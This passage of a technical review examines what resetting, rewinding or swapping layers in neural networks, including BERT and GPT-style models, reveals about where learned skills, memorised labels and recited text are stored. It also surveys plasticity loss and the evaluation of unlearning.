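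Zhou and colleagues then froze layers to find out which ones were responsible for the gain on the flower images. In one version, they froze the early layers after the first round and let only the later layers relearn after each reset. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, so resetting and retraining the later layers alone was not enough to produce the gain.

In the reverse version, the later layers received new random weights at the start of each round and then stayed frozen, so only the early layers and the final output layer trained. Accuracy still rose substantially, even though the signal passed through random layers in the middle of the network. The result was much worse when every round used the same random weights. The early layers apparently improved because they had to work with a different set of later layers each time, which favours features that are useful under many conditions.

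BERT's gain after a reset can therefore come from what the lower layers learn afterward, rather than from removing bad content in the upper layers. Zhou and colleagues describe a related method, RIFLE, which repeatedly resets the final layer of a pretrained image network during fine-tuning. It works by sending larger updates to the early layers. But Zhang and colleagues reset BERT only once, and when they reset a few blocks, the bottom of the network changed less, so the same mechanism may not explain their gains.

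The improved lower layers also proved less useful for other tasks. In *Simulated Annealing in Early Layers Leads to Better Generalization*, Sarfi, Karimpour and colleagues (2023) trained a larger ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet. Later-layer forgetting, which repeatedly resets the upper layers, reached 56.92% accuracy, compared with 54.37% for ordinary training and 49.27% for training ten times as long without resets. They then froze each network and trained a new output layer on other datasets. On flowers, the reset network scored 22.84% and the ordinary one 34.31%. The reset network also trailed on the other four datasets, by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

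Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the resets push task-specific information down into the early layers, which normally hold more general features. Every network scored so low on most of the new datasets that the results are little guide to how well full fine-tuning would have worked. But if the explanation is right, repeated resets change where a network stores what it learns. If an experimenter found general features missing from the lower layers of such a network, the resets would be partly responsible.

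### Restoring the ability to learn

Researchers also use resets when long training has left a network poor at learning new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem as old weights being a poor starting point for new data, which is very close to the optimisation explanation for BERT. Resets are an established practice in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and stores its past experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes periodically resetting the agent's last layers while keeping the stored experience, so that the agent can relearn from it without the habits it formed early on.

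Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), the researchers trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, giving each language 5 billion tokens at a time. After every full cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly, the smallest after the first cycle and one with 83 million weights only after the seventh (280 billion tokens). The researchers restarted the optimiser for each language, so the problem was in the weights. They didn't test resets as a remedy.

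Work on image transformers gives some support to the idea that the trouble is worst in the upper layers. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, trained a 12-block model on 200 small classification tasks in sequence. In the deeper blocks, the weights grew faster and the features collapsed into fewer independent directions. Resetting little-used neurons in the feed-forward parts barely helped, while an optimiser that adjusts the size of its steps helped a lot, which suggests an optimisation problem. But resetting the entire network before each task worked better than continuing from the old weights, so resetting whole upper blocks might still help even though resetting individual neurons barely did.

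A much smaller experiment suggests that the location of the problem can change over time. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) reports on an image transformer with two blocks and no normalisation. At the 30th task, setting the output layer's weights to zero removed a delay in learning in all five runs. From the 60th task on, none of the changes tried on the output layer and the last feed-forward part restored learning in every run. Resetting the top layers may therefore work early and fail later, although this network is very different from BERT.

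Sometimes the kind of weights being reset matters, rather than the layer. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, withheld a skill from small Pythia models until they could no longer learn it. Resetting only the query and key weights made the skill learnable again in all six runs, while resetting the value weights, which determine what attention passes on, never did. The evidence comes from one independent researcher working with small models, but it is a reason to be careful about whole-layer resets, which replace both kinds of weights.

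Milder resets before fine-tuning have given mixed results. Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026), in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, reset the smallest 5 to 25% of the weights in pretrained image networks. The best settings improved a vision transformer by 0.2 to 0.8 points on three datasets, but they picked those settings from 12 after seeing the test scores, which exaggerates the gains. Their best method set the smallest weights to the mean of the pretrained weights. That mean is usually close to zero, so the method probably changed the network very little. Large random replacements made results worse.

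The clearest evidence about language models comes from continued pretraining. Han and colleagues trained a GPT model with about 100 million weights on WikiText-103, then on a mixture of WikiText-103 and broader web text. Before the second phase, they either left the weights unchanged or reset all of them. The full reset did worse, even though the unchanged model had lost some plasticity and the reset model could be trained on all the old text again. The gap narrowed when the first phase had run for too long, but the full reset never did better. In several reinforcement-learning tasks, however, the full reset was competitive with the best methods.

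Their own method, FIRE, changes the weights much less. For each weight matrix W, it looks for the closest matrix W̃ that stretches every input direction by the same amount:

minimise ‖W − W̃‖², subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

Here I is the identity matrix, and the condition means that the columns of W̃ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If W enlarges one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth, FIRE replaces both learned factors with 1 but keeps the learned output directions. Very uneven factors tend to make training difficult, because some directions dominate the updates and others hardly change.

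In the language model, FIRE did better than both the full reset and the unchanged weights. This implies that the old weights held something worth keeping but were a poor starting point. Han and colleagues applied FIRE throughout small networks, not just at the top. Applying it only to BERT's top blocks would allow a useful comparison with the random reset. If FIRE brought the same gain, the improvement in fine-tuning would not depend on erasing everything those blocks had learned.

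## If a layer can be reset without loss, was it holding nothing?

The argument from a harmless reset to an empty layer runs as follows:

1. After the reset, the network scored as well as before on some test.
2. If the layer had held learned content, the score would have fallen.
3. Therefore, the layer held no learned content.

The experiment supports the first premise but not the second. We can still conclude that the network could pass that test without the layer's trained weights, given what the other layers contained and any retraining that followed. That may be enough for an engineer who wants a cheaper model for one task. But a claim about where a network stores its learned content also depends on the second premise, which can fail in several ways.

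### Two layers can hold the same content

Suppose layers A and B each add the right answer to the residual stream with strength 1, and the network answers correctly whenever the total is at least 0.5. A reset layer adds nothing useful.

| Layers reset | Total strength | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Correct |
| A | 1 | Correct |
| B | 1 | Correct |
| A and B | 0 | Wrong |

Suppose two layers, A and B, each hold the answer, and no other layer does. Resetting either one alone does no harm, because the other is still intact. An experimenter who reset one layer at a time and counted correct answers would therefore conclude that both were empty, even though resetting both together would lose the answer.

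Resetting both layers reveals the problem, and in image networks joint resets did far more damage than single ones. But the experimenter has to know which layers to combine. A 24-layer model has 276 pairs of layers and 2,024 sets of three, and if three layers hold the same answer, testing every pair will miss it. Measuring strength as well as correctness also helps in this example, because a single reset lowers the strength from 2 to 1 even though the answer stays correct.

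In a real network, though, even a finer measure may hardly change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the right name to the output, and the right name's score exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57. Removing them changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

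Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, since removing either one changes nothing. They therefore measure each candidate twice:

growth = (effect of removing it once the main components are gone) − (effect of removing it while they are present)

In the two-layer example, removing B makes the answer wrong only if A is already gone, so B has positive growth, while an empty layer has none. In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing three other heads first, whose loss did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The method therefore works only if the experimenter already knows one of the copies. For resets,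 the equivalent would be to keep one suspected layer reset while testing each of the others.

### Other layers can compensate without holding a copy

Self-repair is when later parts of a network make up for damage to an earlier part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 32-layer Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They replaced one layer's attention output with its output for a different prompt, then measured how much each later part contributed to the model's original answer.

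When McGrath and colleagues removed a component in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the answer's lost score. A later attention sublayer often contributed more than it had before, and some later feed-forward sublayers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

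Self-repair is much less regular in ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) replaced the output of single attention heads in several families of models. The rest of the model compensated only partly on average, and the amount varied widely from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding what was lost. The paper estimates that perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what is left. A reset layer may get less help from this, because its random weights add a new vector in place of the old one.

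Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether anything switches on to make the repair. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal from those neurons in steps. Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its size. Backups that switch on only after a failure would have stayed inactive until the signal had fallen far enough. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, which opposed the signal even in the undamaged model.

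A counterweight can look like repair. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 to the right answer's score and layer 20 reacts by subtracting 2. Resetting layer 10 removes both effects, so the score falls by only 1. The reset understates layer 10's contribution by two thirds, even though no other layer holds a copy of its content, as a backup would. Ahmad and colleagues also found counterweights among the GPT-2 heads that handle the "Mary and John" task, so some apparent backups there may not be copies.

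Self-repair explains harmless resets in the middle of a network better than harmless resets at the very top, because the compensation has to come from later parts, and only the final normalisation and the output unit come after the last layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that, in transformers that make predictions from tables of data, performance recovered in the following layers after the experimenters skipped a middle or later layer, but mostly not after they skipped an early one.

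### Retraining can put the content back

If training follows the reset, a good score may depend on what the network learned afterward. One way to summarise the result is a recovery ratio:

recovery = (reset − all random) / (intact − all random)

Each term is a network's score after the same further training. "Reset" is the score of the partly reset network, "intact" is that of the network that kept all its trained weights, and "all random" is that of a network that started with only random weights. If these scores are 87%, 90% and 60%, the ratio is (87 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.9.

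The reset layers may have held half of the useful content, with retraining rebuilding most of what was lost, so we can't conclude that the layers left alone held 90% of it. Subtracting the all-random score doesn't solve this, because it removes only what the retraining data can teach a network that starts from random weights. A network with some trained layers can often learn more from the same data, so it may relearn things that the random network couldn't learn.

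A better test leaves the content being tested out of the retraining data. If the network still shows that content afterward, it must have come from the weights that were not reset. Muller and colleagues did this when they retrained a partly reset model in one language and tested it in others. For memorised wrong labels, the equivalent test is to retrain only on correctly labelled examples.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used the same principle to test unlearning, which means training a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, the birth cities of invented people. Kaleem then made each model unlearn some of these facts, retrained it on half of the forgotten people, and tested it on the other half. The cities were assigned arbitrarily, so one person's birth city couldn't reveal another's. Kaleem compared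 the results with those of a model that had never learned the forgotten facts.

Kaleem put the results on a scale much like the recovery ratio, with 0 for the model never taught the facts and 1 for a model that still had them. Qwen models treated with one unlearning method scored between 0.70 and 0.84 when measured by relearning, but between 0.01 and 0.11 when measured by linear probes about three quarters of the way up the network. The facts would have seemed gone if we had only the probe results. A second unlearning method scored 0.00 by probe and 3.2 by relearning. A model can't retain 320% of a set of facts, so these scores aren't fractions of surviving content, and we shouldn't read a recovery ratio of 0.9 that way either.

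Erased content can return even when the new training data are unrelated to it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports this in a network small enough for researchers to trace how it encoded each item. Training on unrelated items partly reversed the weight changes made during the erasure. The network had used some of the same features for the erased item and for others, which may be why training on the others helped restore it. A randomised layer keeps no trace of its old weights, so after a reset this kind of recovery would have to draw on the other layers.

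If the content doesn't return, the result is harder to interpret, because the other layers may still hold it in a form that the retrained layers haven't learned to use.

Relearning speed can reveal traces of earlier training that ordinary scores miss. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognisers on German, then switched them to French until they could no longer recognise German. These models reached 93.6% accuracy in French, almost the same as the 93.7% reached by models trained only on French. When both kinds were then trained on German, the ones that had learned it before reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from having learned German in particular, not just any earlier language.

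The speedup in relearning was much larger in robot control. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a pretrained model relearned forgotten tasks in less than 10% of the steps it first needed. A model without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as the first time. Fast relearning is evidence that something useful survived in the network, but it doesn't show which layers held it.

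### Random layers can do useful work

The argument for an empty layer also assumes that random weights contribute nothing. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested how much a transformer can do with random layers. They built models with two layers, left both at their random starting values, and trained only the embeddings and the output unit. The models had to:

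- add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199;
- find the value that had followed a given marker earlier in a sequence;
- add two ten-digit numbers;
- check whether a string of brackets was balanced.

With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the random models reached 100% on all four tasks (the median of ten runs). With vectors of only 16 numbers, they scored from 1.3% on the remainder task to 87.3% on brackets. Zhong and Andreas explain that training the embeddings steers the inputs into a small part of the vector space where the random layers already compute something suitable. A wide network has more random computations that training can use.

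If an experimenter resets a layer, retrains the network and tests it on addition, the network may do as well with the reset layer as it did with the trained one. The trained layer could still have contained a working method for addition that was easy to replace.

The random models did far worse at memorising an arbitrary table linking pairs of numbers to a third. With vectors of 128 numbers, a fully trained model memorised 80.5% of the entries and one with random layers only 4.5%. The fully trained model had 2.5 times as many weights to train, but it stored about seven times as much information per trainable weight. Random layers may compute something close to a general procedure, but they are very unlikely to contain thousands of arbitrary associations. If resetting a layer does no harm, that is therefore better evidence that the layer held few facts than that it held few skills, provided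 the test covers the facts in question and the retraining data don't teach them.

These models were small, and their embeddings had adapted to one particular set of random weights. A network tested immediately after a reset has had no chance to adapt. If the network is then retrained, the experimenter can freeze the random layer and compare the result with that of deleting the layer. This comparison showed that random blocks helped ResNet-152 on ImageNet.

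### Which random weights?

The outcome of a reset also depends on the choice of random weights. Raghu, Matsoukas and their colleagues controlled for the size of the weights by giving the random weights the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Shuffling the trained weights within a layer is a stricter control, because it keeps every value and changes only their arrangement.

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, used this control on a vision transformer. They trained it to fill in missing symbols in strings of nested brackets, then to classify the photographs in CIFAR-100. In some runs they shuffled the weights within each layer between the two phases, and in others they kept only a third of the bracket-trained layers and gave the rest ordinary random weights.

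| Weights at the start of image training | Accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random | 68.52% | 0 |
| Bracket-trained, all layers | 71.98% | 1 |
| Bracket-trained, then shuffled | 69.51% | 0.29 |
| First four layers only | 68.91% | 0.11 |
| Middle four layers only | 70.19% | 0.48 |
| Final four layers only | 71.66% | 0.91 |

The shuffled weights kept 29% of the gain, so most of the gain depended on how training had arranged the weights. If the experiment had used only the ordinary random baseline, all of the gain would have seemed to come from the arrangement.

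The final four layers alone provided 91% of the gain, so in this case the upper layers held most of what was useful for the next task. Shinnick and colleagues contrast this with ordinary pretraining on images, where the early layers usually matter most. Where a network stores useful content evidently depends on what it has learned as well as on a layer's height.

The shares for the three groups add up to 1.5. If each group held a separate part of the useful content, and the parts added together, the shares would add up to 1. So the groups must overlap in what they provide, or training must make up for some of what is missing. Either way, we can't divide the content among the layers by measuring how well the network does with each group.

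Training may change a layer a great deal even when the trained layer and a random one give the same result. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a layer's input a simple linear decoder could reconstruct from its output. They used convolutional image networks and copied one property at a time from the trained weights onto random ones, such as the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its inputs or the amount of stretching in each direction.

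In ResNet-50, the trained and random layers differed by only 0.003 on average, on a scale where 1 means perfect reconstruction, but this small difference hid larger changes in opposite directions. Copying the trained directions raised the score by 0.035, while copying the amounts of stretching lowered it by 0.021 and matching how often each unit was active lowered it by 0.022. No single property explained the difference between trained and random layers in every network, so matching one property, such as variance, doesn't leave learned content as the only difference between a random layer and a trained one.

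Spiridonov and colleagues found that random layers preserved slightly more of their input than trained ones did in ten of the 13 networks they tested. They didn't measure the effects of resets, but this result may help explain why some resets do little damage. Training often teaches a layer to discard details, whereas a random layer may pass more of them on for later layers to use.

### The test may not ask for what was lost

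A reset can remove rare facts while barely changing an average score. If one token in 500 depends on facts held in the reset layer, losing all those facts would lower next-token accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which an experimenter could dismiss as noise.

Whether a model seems to have lost something also depends on how it is tested. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. In one set of runs, they dropped half the rules. The models soon generated almost no sequences that used the dropped rules. But when such a sequence appeared in the input, they could still interpret it and predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. An experimenter who checked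 only the sequences the models generated would have concluded far too early that they had forgotten the rules.

Kaleem found a similar gap by comparing accuracy with probability. Some of the models had unlearned the birth cities with their lower layers frozen, so whatever those layers had encoded was certainly intact. These models were almost as inaccurate as one that had never learned the cities. But the correct city had an average log-probability of −9 in the version of GPT-2 that was never taught the cities, and −28 and −46 in two versions that had unlearned them. Lack of training on a person would not make the correct city so improbable. Part of the drop was general damage, since the probabilities also fell for people whom no model had learned about, but they fell further for people whose cities had been unlearned.

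Testing more skills, more facts and more ways of asking for them can narrow this gap but can't close it, because experimenters can only show that a layer wasn't needed for what they tested.

### A harmful reset doesn't prove that content was lost

A reset that ruins a network's performance also doesn't prove that the layer held essential content, because the other layers may be unable to use what the random weights produce. In the digit classifiers, resetting the upper layers to new random weights ruined performance, while resetting them to the random weights they had before training did little harm, although neither set of weights contained anything learned from the digits.

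*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes damage caused by missing information from damage caused by misleading output. The method replaces a component's output with the same vector for every input, choosing the vector that does the least damage. This constant carries no information about the input, so if a randomly reset layer does more damage than the constant, the extra damage must come from misleading output. For example, if a reset lowers a score by 30 points and the best constant lowers it by 5, at least 25 of the 30 points are due to misleading output. Some of the remaining 5 may be too, because even the best constant can mislead later layers.

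Work on deleting layers from language models suggests this kind of mismatch can be substantial. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the damage to a difference in the size of the signals on either side of the gap, and repairs it with a single matrix. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) also inserts a linear map wherever layers are missing, and calculates it directly without further training. A square matrix has about a twelfth as many weights as a standard transformer layer, so it can't replace everything the deleted layers contained. But because these maps are fitted to the network's activations, they may reproduce some of the deleted layers' work as well as correct the mismatch.

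The first layer of a language model may be an extreme case. Lad and colleagues suggest that it extends the embedding, turning each token into the form that all the other layers were trained to process. Without it, the models' predictions all became very uncertain. This could happen even if the first layer held few facts, because the layers above would be unable to use their own learned content.

Changing a layer can also hide content stored elsewhere. In one of Kaleem's models, unlearning changed only the last of GPT-2's 12 layers and the final normalisation. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 100% to about 15%. The 11 layers below were unchanged, and the answers could still be read from their outputs, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the facts were stored in the top layer.

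Swapping in layers from another trained network avoids part of this problem. Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between their German-then-French models and the French-only ones. The replacement layers could already process speech but had never learned German. The researchers retuned only the parts at each join, using French recordings, so that the signals would match without teaching the models any German. Exchanging the lowest four of the 12 encoder layers reduced the advantage in relearning German the most. This is better evidence of location than a random reset would give, because it compares working layers that differ in what they have learned.

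The table gives the strongest conclusion that each kind of result supports on its own.

| Experiment and result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reset one layer without retraining; the score holds | The network doesn't need that layer's trained weights for this test while the other layers are intact. |
| Reset one layer without retraining; the score falls | The network can't do the test as well with these replacement weights. The cause may be lost content or a mismatch. |
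| Reset several layers together without retraining; the score holds | The other layers hold enough for this test, and the reset layers weren't its only source of anything essential. |
| Delete a layer without retraining; the score holds | The network needs neither the layer's content nor any computation in its place for this test. |
| Reset layers and retrain on the task; the score recovers | The remaining weights and the retraining data are enough together. The reset layers may have held useful content that the network relearned. |
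| Reset layers and retrain without the content in question; the network still shows it | The weights that survived the reset hold enough to reproduce that content. |
| Reset layers and retrain without the content in question; the network no longer shows it | The reset removed either the content or the network's means of using it, and the retraining data couldn't restore it. |
| Retrain a network that seems to have forgotten something; it relearns faster than a comparable network that never knew it | Something useful for that content survived, but its location is unknown. |
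| Train from intact weights and from shuffled ones; the intact weights do better | The arrangement of the trained weights helps the network learn this task. |
| Swap in layers from a trained network that lacks the content and retune the joins; a specific advantage shrinks | The original layers contributed to that advantage. Other layers may have contributed too. |

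## Are memorised examples stored in the upper layers, and does a reset remove them?

A memorised example is easier to trace than a general skill, because a researcher can create one by giving a training picture a wrong label, such as "truck" for a photograph of a cat. Experiments of this kind led to a common view that the lower layers learn general features and the upper layers memorise the exceptions. If that is right, resetting the upper layers should remove memorised examples and leave most of what the network has learned intact.

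### The case for the upper layers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) summarise their findings in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* as "early layers generalize while later layers memorize". At each layer of an image network, they found the 30 training pictures whose activations were most similar to a given picture's and took a vote among their labels. A picture's prediction depth is the lowest layer at which this vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in every layer above. Confusing and mislabelled pictures tended to have a greater prediction depth. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 40% of the training pictures, the vote in early layers gave many mislabelled pictures their true class, and the vote in later layers switched to the assigned one.

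The vote shows where in the network the wrong label wins, but the label may be stored elsewhere. An early layer could add a small signal that identifies the cat photograph without changing which pictures it most resembles, and later layers could amplify that signal until the network gives the wrong label. Baldock and colleagues didn't reset any layers, so their results can't rule this out.

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to part of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a VGG-16 network on it for 1,000 epochs and measured how cleanly each layer separated the classes. At the end of training, the early layers still grouped mislabelled pictures by their true class. Grouping by the assigned labels appeared abruptly in the last few convolutional layers. The researchers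 then changed the weights by rewinding one layer at a time to its state earlier in training. When they rewound only the last convolutional layer and left the three layers above it alone, the network's accuracy on new pictures was more than 90% of the best they could get by stopping training early.

Rewinding works here because the network learns the wrong labels late in training. Stephenson and colleagues explain the delay using the gradient for the final layer. For the weight that connects unit β to class α, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

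−average over all pictures x of P(α|x) × (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)

Here P(α|x) is 1 if the training label of picture x is α and 0 otherwise, φ_β(x) is the activity of unit β, and φ̄_β is its average activity. Pictures of real trucks tend to activate some of the same units, so their contributions add up. Pictures randomly labelled "truck" have little in common, so their contributions mostly cancel. The correct labels therefore dominate early training, and the wrong labels have hardly affected the weights in an early checkpoint.

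But the 90% figure is for new pictures, and it doesn't measure how many of the wrong labels the rewound network could still produce. The last convolutional layer might have hurt accuracy by using memorised information held in other layers.

### Wrong labels survive most single-layer resets

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested mislabelled examples directly. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to an incorrect class, then trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs each.

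The first experiment compared the gradients from correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures. The mislabelled pictures, a tenth of the total, contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the correctly labelled ones together, and no layer stood out. The two contributions also pointed in largely opposite directions. In ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, their cosine similarity stayed below −0.75 for most of the period in which the network learned the wrong labels. Memorisation therefore pushed the weights in every layer to change, although a large gradient doesn't prove that a layer ends up storing anything.

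Next they rewound layers, or groups of layers in the two larger networks, one at a time. Until epoch 30, the networks gave fewer than 20% of the mislabelled pictures their assigned labels. Rewinding the final layers to a checkpoint from before epoch 30 had little effect, although it should have removed most of the memorised labels if those layers held them. Rewinding other layers did have an effect, but which layers mattered depended on the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the most important group was the third on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The same layers also mattered for correctly labelled pictures, so rewinding them may have damaged the network generally rather than specifically removing memorised labels.

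To get around this problem, Maini and colleagues re-initialised one layer of ResNet-9, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, even though the reset layer had not been retrained on those pictures.

Training on correctly labelled pictures can't teach a layer that one particular cat is a truck, so the wrong labels must have come from the frozen layers. For a layer near the output, a likely explanation is that the layers below already produce truck-like activations for the cat photograph, so any new layer that learns to recognise trucks will classify the photograph as a truck.

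Maini and colleagues point out that this test is conclusive only when the wrong labels come back, which shows that the reset layer was redundant for memorisation. If they don't come back, the layer may still have been redundant, because many different sets of weights classify the correctly labelled pictures well and only some of them preserve the wrong labels. For example, while retraining the fifth layer of the MNIST network, the network at one point gave more than 70% of the mislabelled pictures their assigned labels, but by the end it did so for fewer than 10%. The peak shows that the other layers held most of the wrong labels, although someone who looked only at the final score would wrongly conclude that the fifth layer held them.

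These retraining runs reset only one layer at a time, so they don't show whether two upper layers hold copies of the same labels. They do rule out the simplest version of the upper-layer view, that ResNet-9 stores its exceptions only in the final layer. This is compatible with Stephenson and colleagues' result, since a network can do better on new pictures while the wrong labels survive in other layers. The experiments also differed a lot, as VGG-16 has no residual connections and was trained for 20 times as long.

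Maini and colleagues repeated the test with unusual pictures whose labels were correct. They retrained each layer on typical pictures only, and every layer could reach full accuracy on the unusual ones. This is weaker evidence than the test with mislabelled pictures, because a layer can learn something about an unusual bird from typical birds but nothing about a cat labelled "truck" from typical cats.

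### A few neurons in many layers

Maini and colleagues also counted how many neurons they had to switch off to change the network's answer for one picture. In convolutional layers, they counted each channel as one neuron. At each step, they chose the neuron whose removal should do the most harm to that picture's answer and the least to the answers for other pictures. On average, they had to switch off 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of picture.

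They conclude that a small set of neurons spread across the network holds each memorised example. But the network's answers to mislabelled pictures may instead be easier to overturn. Baldock and colleagues found that when a picture's answer settled late, the winning class had a smaller lead over the runner-up. Removing fewer neurons is enough to overturn a smaller lead, even if many neurons contributed to it.

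In another experiment, Maini and colleagues controlled where the memorising happened. They set aside some neurons in every layer of ResNet-9 and made a few of them active only when a particular training picture appeared. After training on CIFAR-10, they switched off all these reserved neurons. The network then gave 3.1% of the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, down from 99.3%, while its accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. The location of memorised examples therefore depends partly on how a network is trained, and may not be the same in every network.

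### Wrong labels in language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran similar experiments on BERT and three other language models with 12 layers each. They fine-tuned every model separately on 12 classification tasks, with wrong labels on 15% of the training examples. Then they changed between one and 12 neighbouring layers in two ways:

- In retraining, they rewound the chosen layers to their pretrained weights, froze the others, and trained for five epochs on correctly labelled examples.
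- In swapping, they replaced the chosen layers with those of a second model, which they had fine-tuned in the same way but with the correct labels throughout.

They first checked whether these methods could find memorised labels in a known place. They trained models in which the task with wrong labels could change only two layers. Retraining and swapping both identified those layers almost perfectly. Probes and gradients did much worse, and their top-scoring layer was correct only a little over 60% of the time. The check somewhat favours retraining and swapping, because those methods replace whole layers and the memorising was confined to whole layers.

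In the ordinary models, changing even the most damaging single layer removed fewer than 15% of the wrong labels for most combinations of model and task. Dankers and Titov looked more closely at two tasks in a model called OPT, where they had to change seven to ten of its 12 layers to remove all the wrong labels. They reset far more layers together than Maini and colleagues did, and still found no small group of layers that held all the wrong labels.

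To compare tasks, Dankers and Titov calculated a centre of gravity:

centre = α₁ × 1 + α₂ × 2 + … + α₁₂ × 12

Each α is one layer's importance for the wrong labels, scaled so that all 12 add up to 1. If every layer mattered equally, the centre would be 6.5. The measured centres were near the middle but generally leaned toward the lower layers, contrary to the view that memorised examples are stored in the upper layers. The order of the tasks was similar across the four models, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 in the retraining tests.

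Upper layers mattered more for tasks such as sorting questions or news by topic than for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In general, the better a model did on new examples of a task, the higher the layers in which it memorised the exceptions. Dankers and Titov therefore don't reject the upper-layer view completely, because models tend to generalise in lower layers and memorise in higher ones on tasks they handle well.

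In the same study, the activations for mislabelled examples moved gradually from layer to layer, away from the true class and toward the assigned one, starting in the lowest layers. Swapping the bottom six layers stopped this movement on every task, but swapping the top six did so on only a few. One reason may be that changing the bottom layers, like resetting them, also disturbs the layers above. The swapped models made errors on only 0.3% of the correctly labelled training examples on average, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

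### Recited text

Language models also memorise passages of text, so memorisation can be studied in them without mislabelling any examples. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found 442 passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model, had memorised. Given the first 50 tokens, it reproduced the next 50 exactly. Many layers were involved, but the gradients in the lower layers were larger for memorised passages than for other text. The researchers then trained the model to stop reproducing these passages while keeping its predictions for other text the same. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as updating all of them, but updating a random 0.1% didn't work.

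One attention head in a low layer attended mostly to rare words in the prompt, which would help identify a passage. Changing a single word could also disrupt the recitation. In one case, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, with a random token reduced the number of correct tokens by 45.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied larger models, Pythia versions with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. They estimated how much each training update changed the loss on a given passage:

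change in loss = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

In this formula, u is the update, Φ is the gradient of the passage's loss averaged along the path of the update, and the cosine measures how well the two line up. A strongly positive cosine means the update made the passage easier to predict. Because the product is a sum over weights, the researchers could divide it among the layers. The whole model contributed to memorisation, but the contributions were largest in the lower layers. Most of the forgetting caused by later training on other text also happened there, which may be why a model has to see many passages repeatedly before it can recite them.

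They then set the most influential weights inside the layers to zero. Zeroing a tiny fraction of the weights stopped nearly all the recitation in their sample, with little effect on the loss for other text. In models with up to a billion weights, removing a single attention head in a low layer could do the same. The sample had only 64 memorised passages per model, and the estimates relied on simulated updates because the original optimiser data were unavailable.

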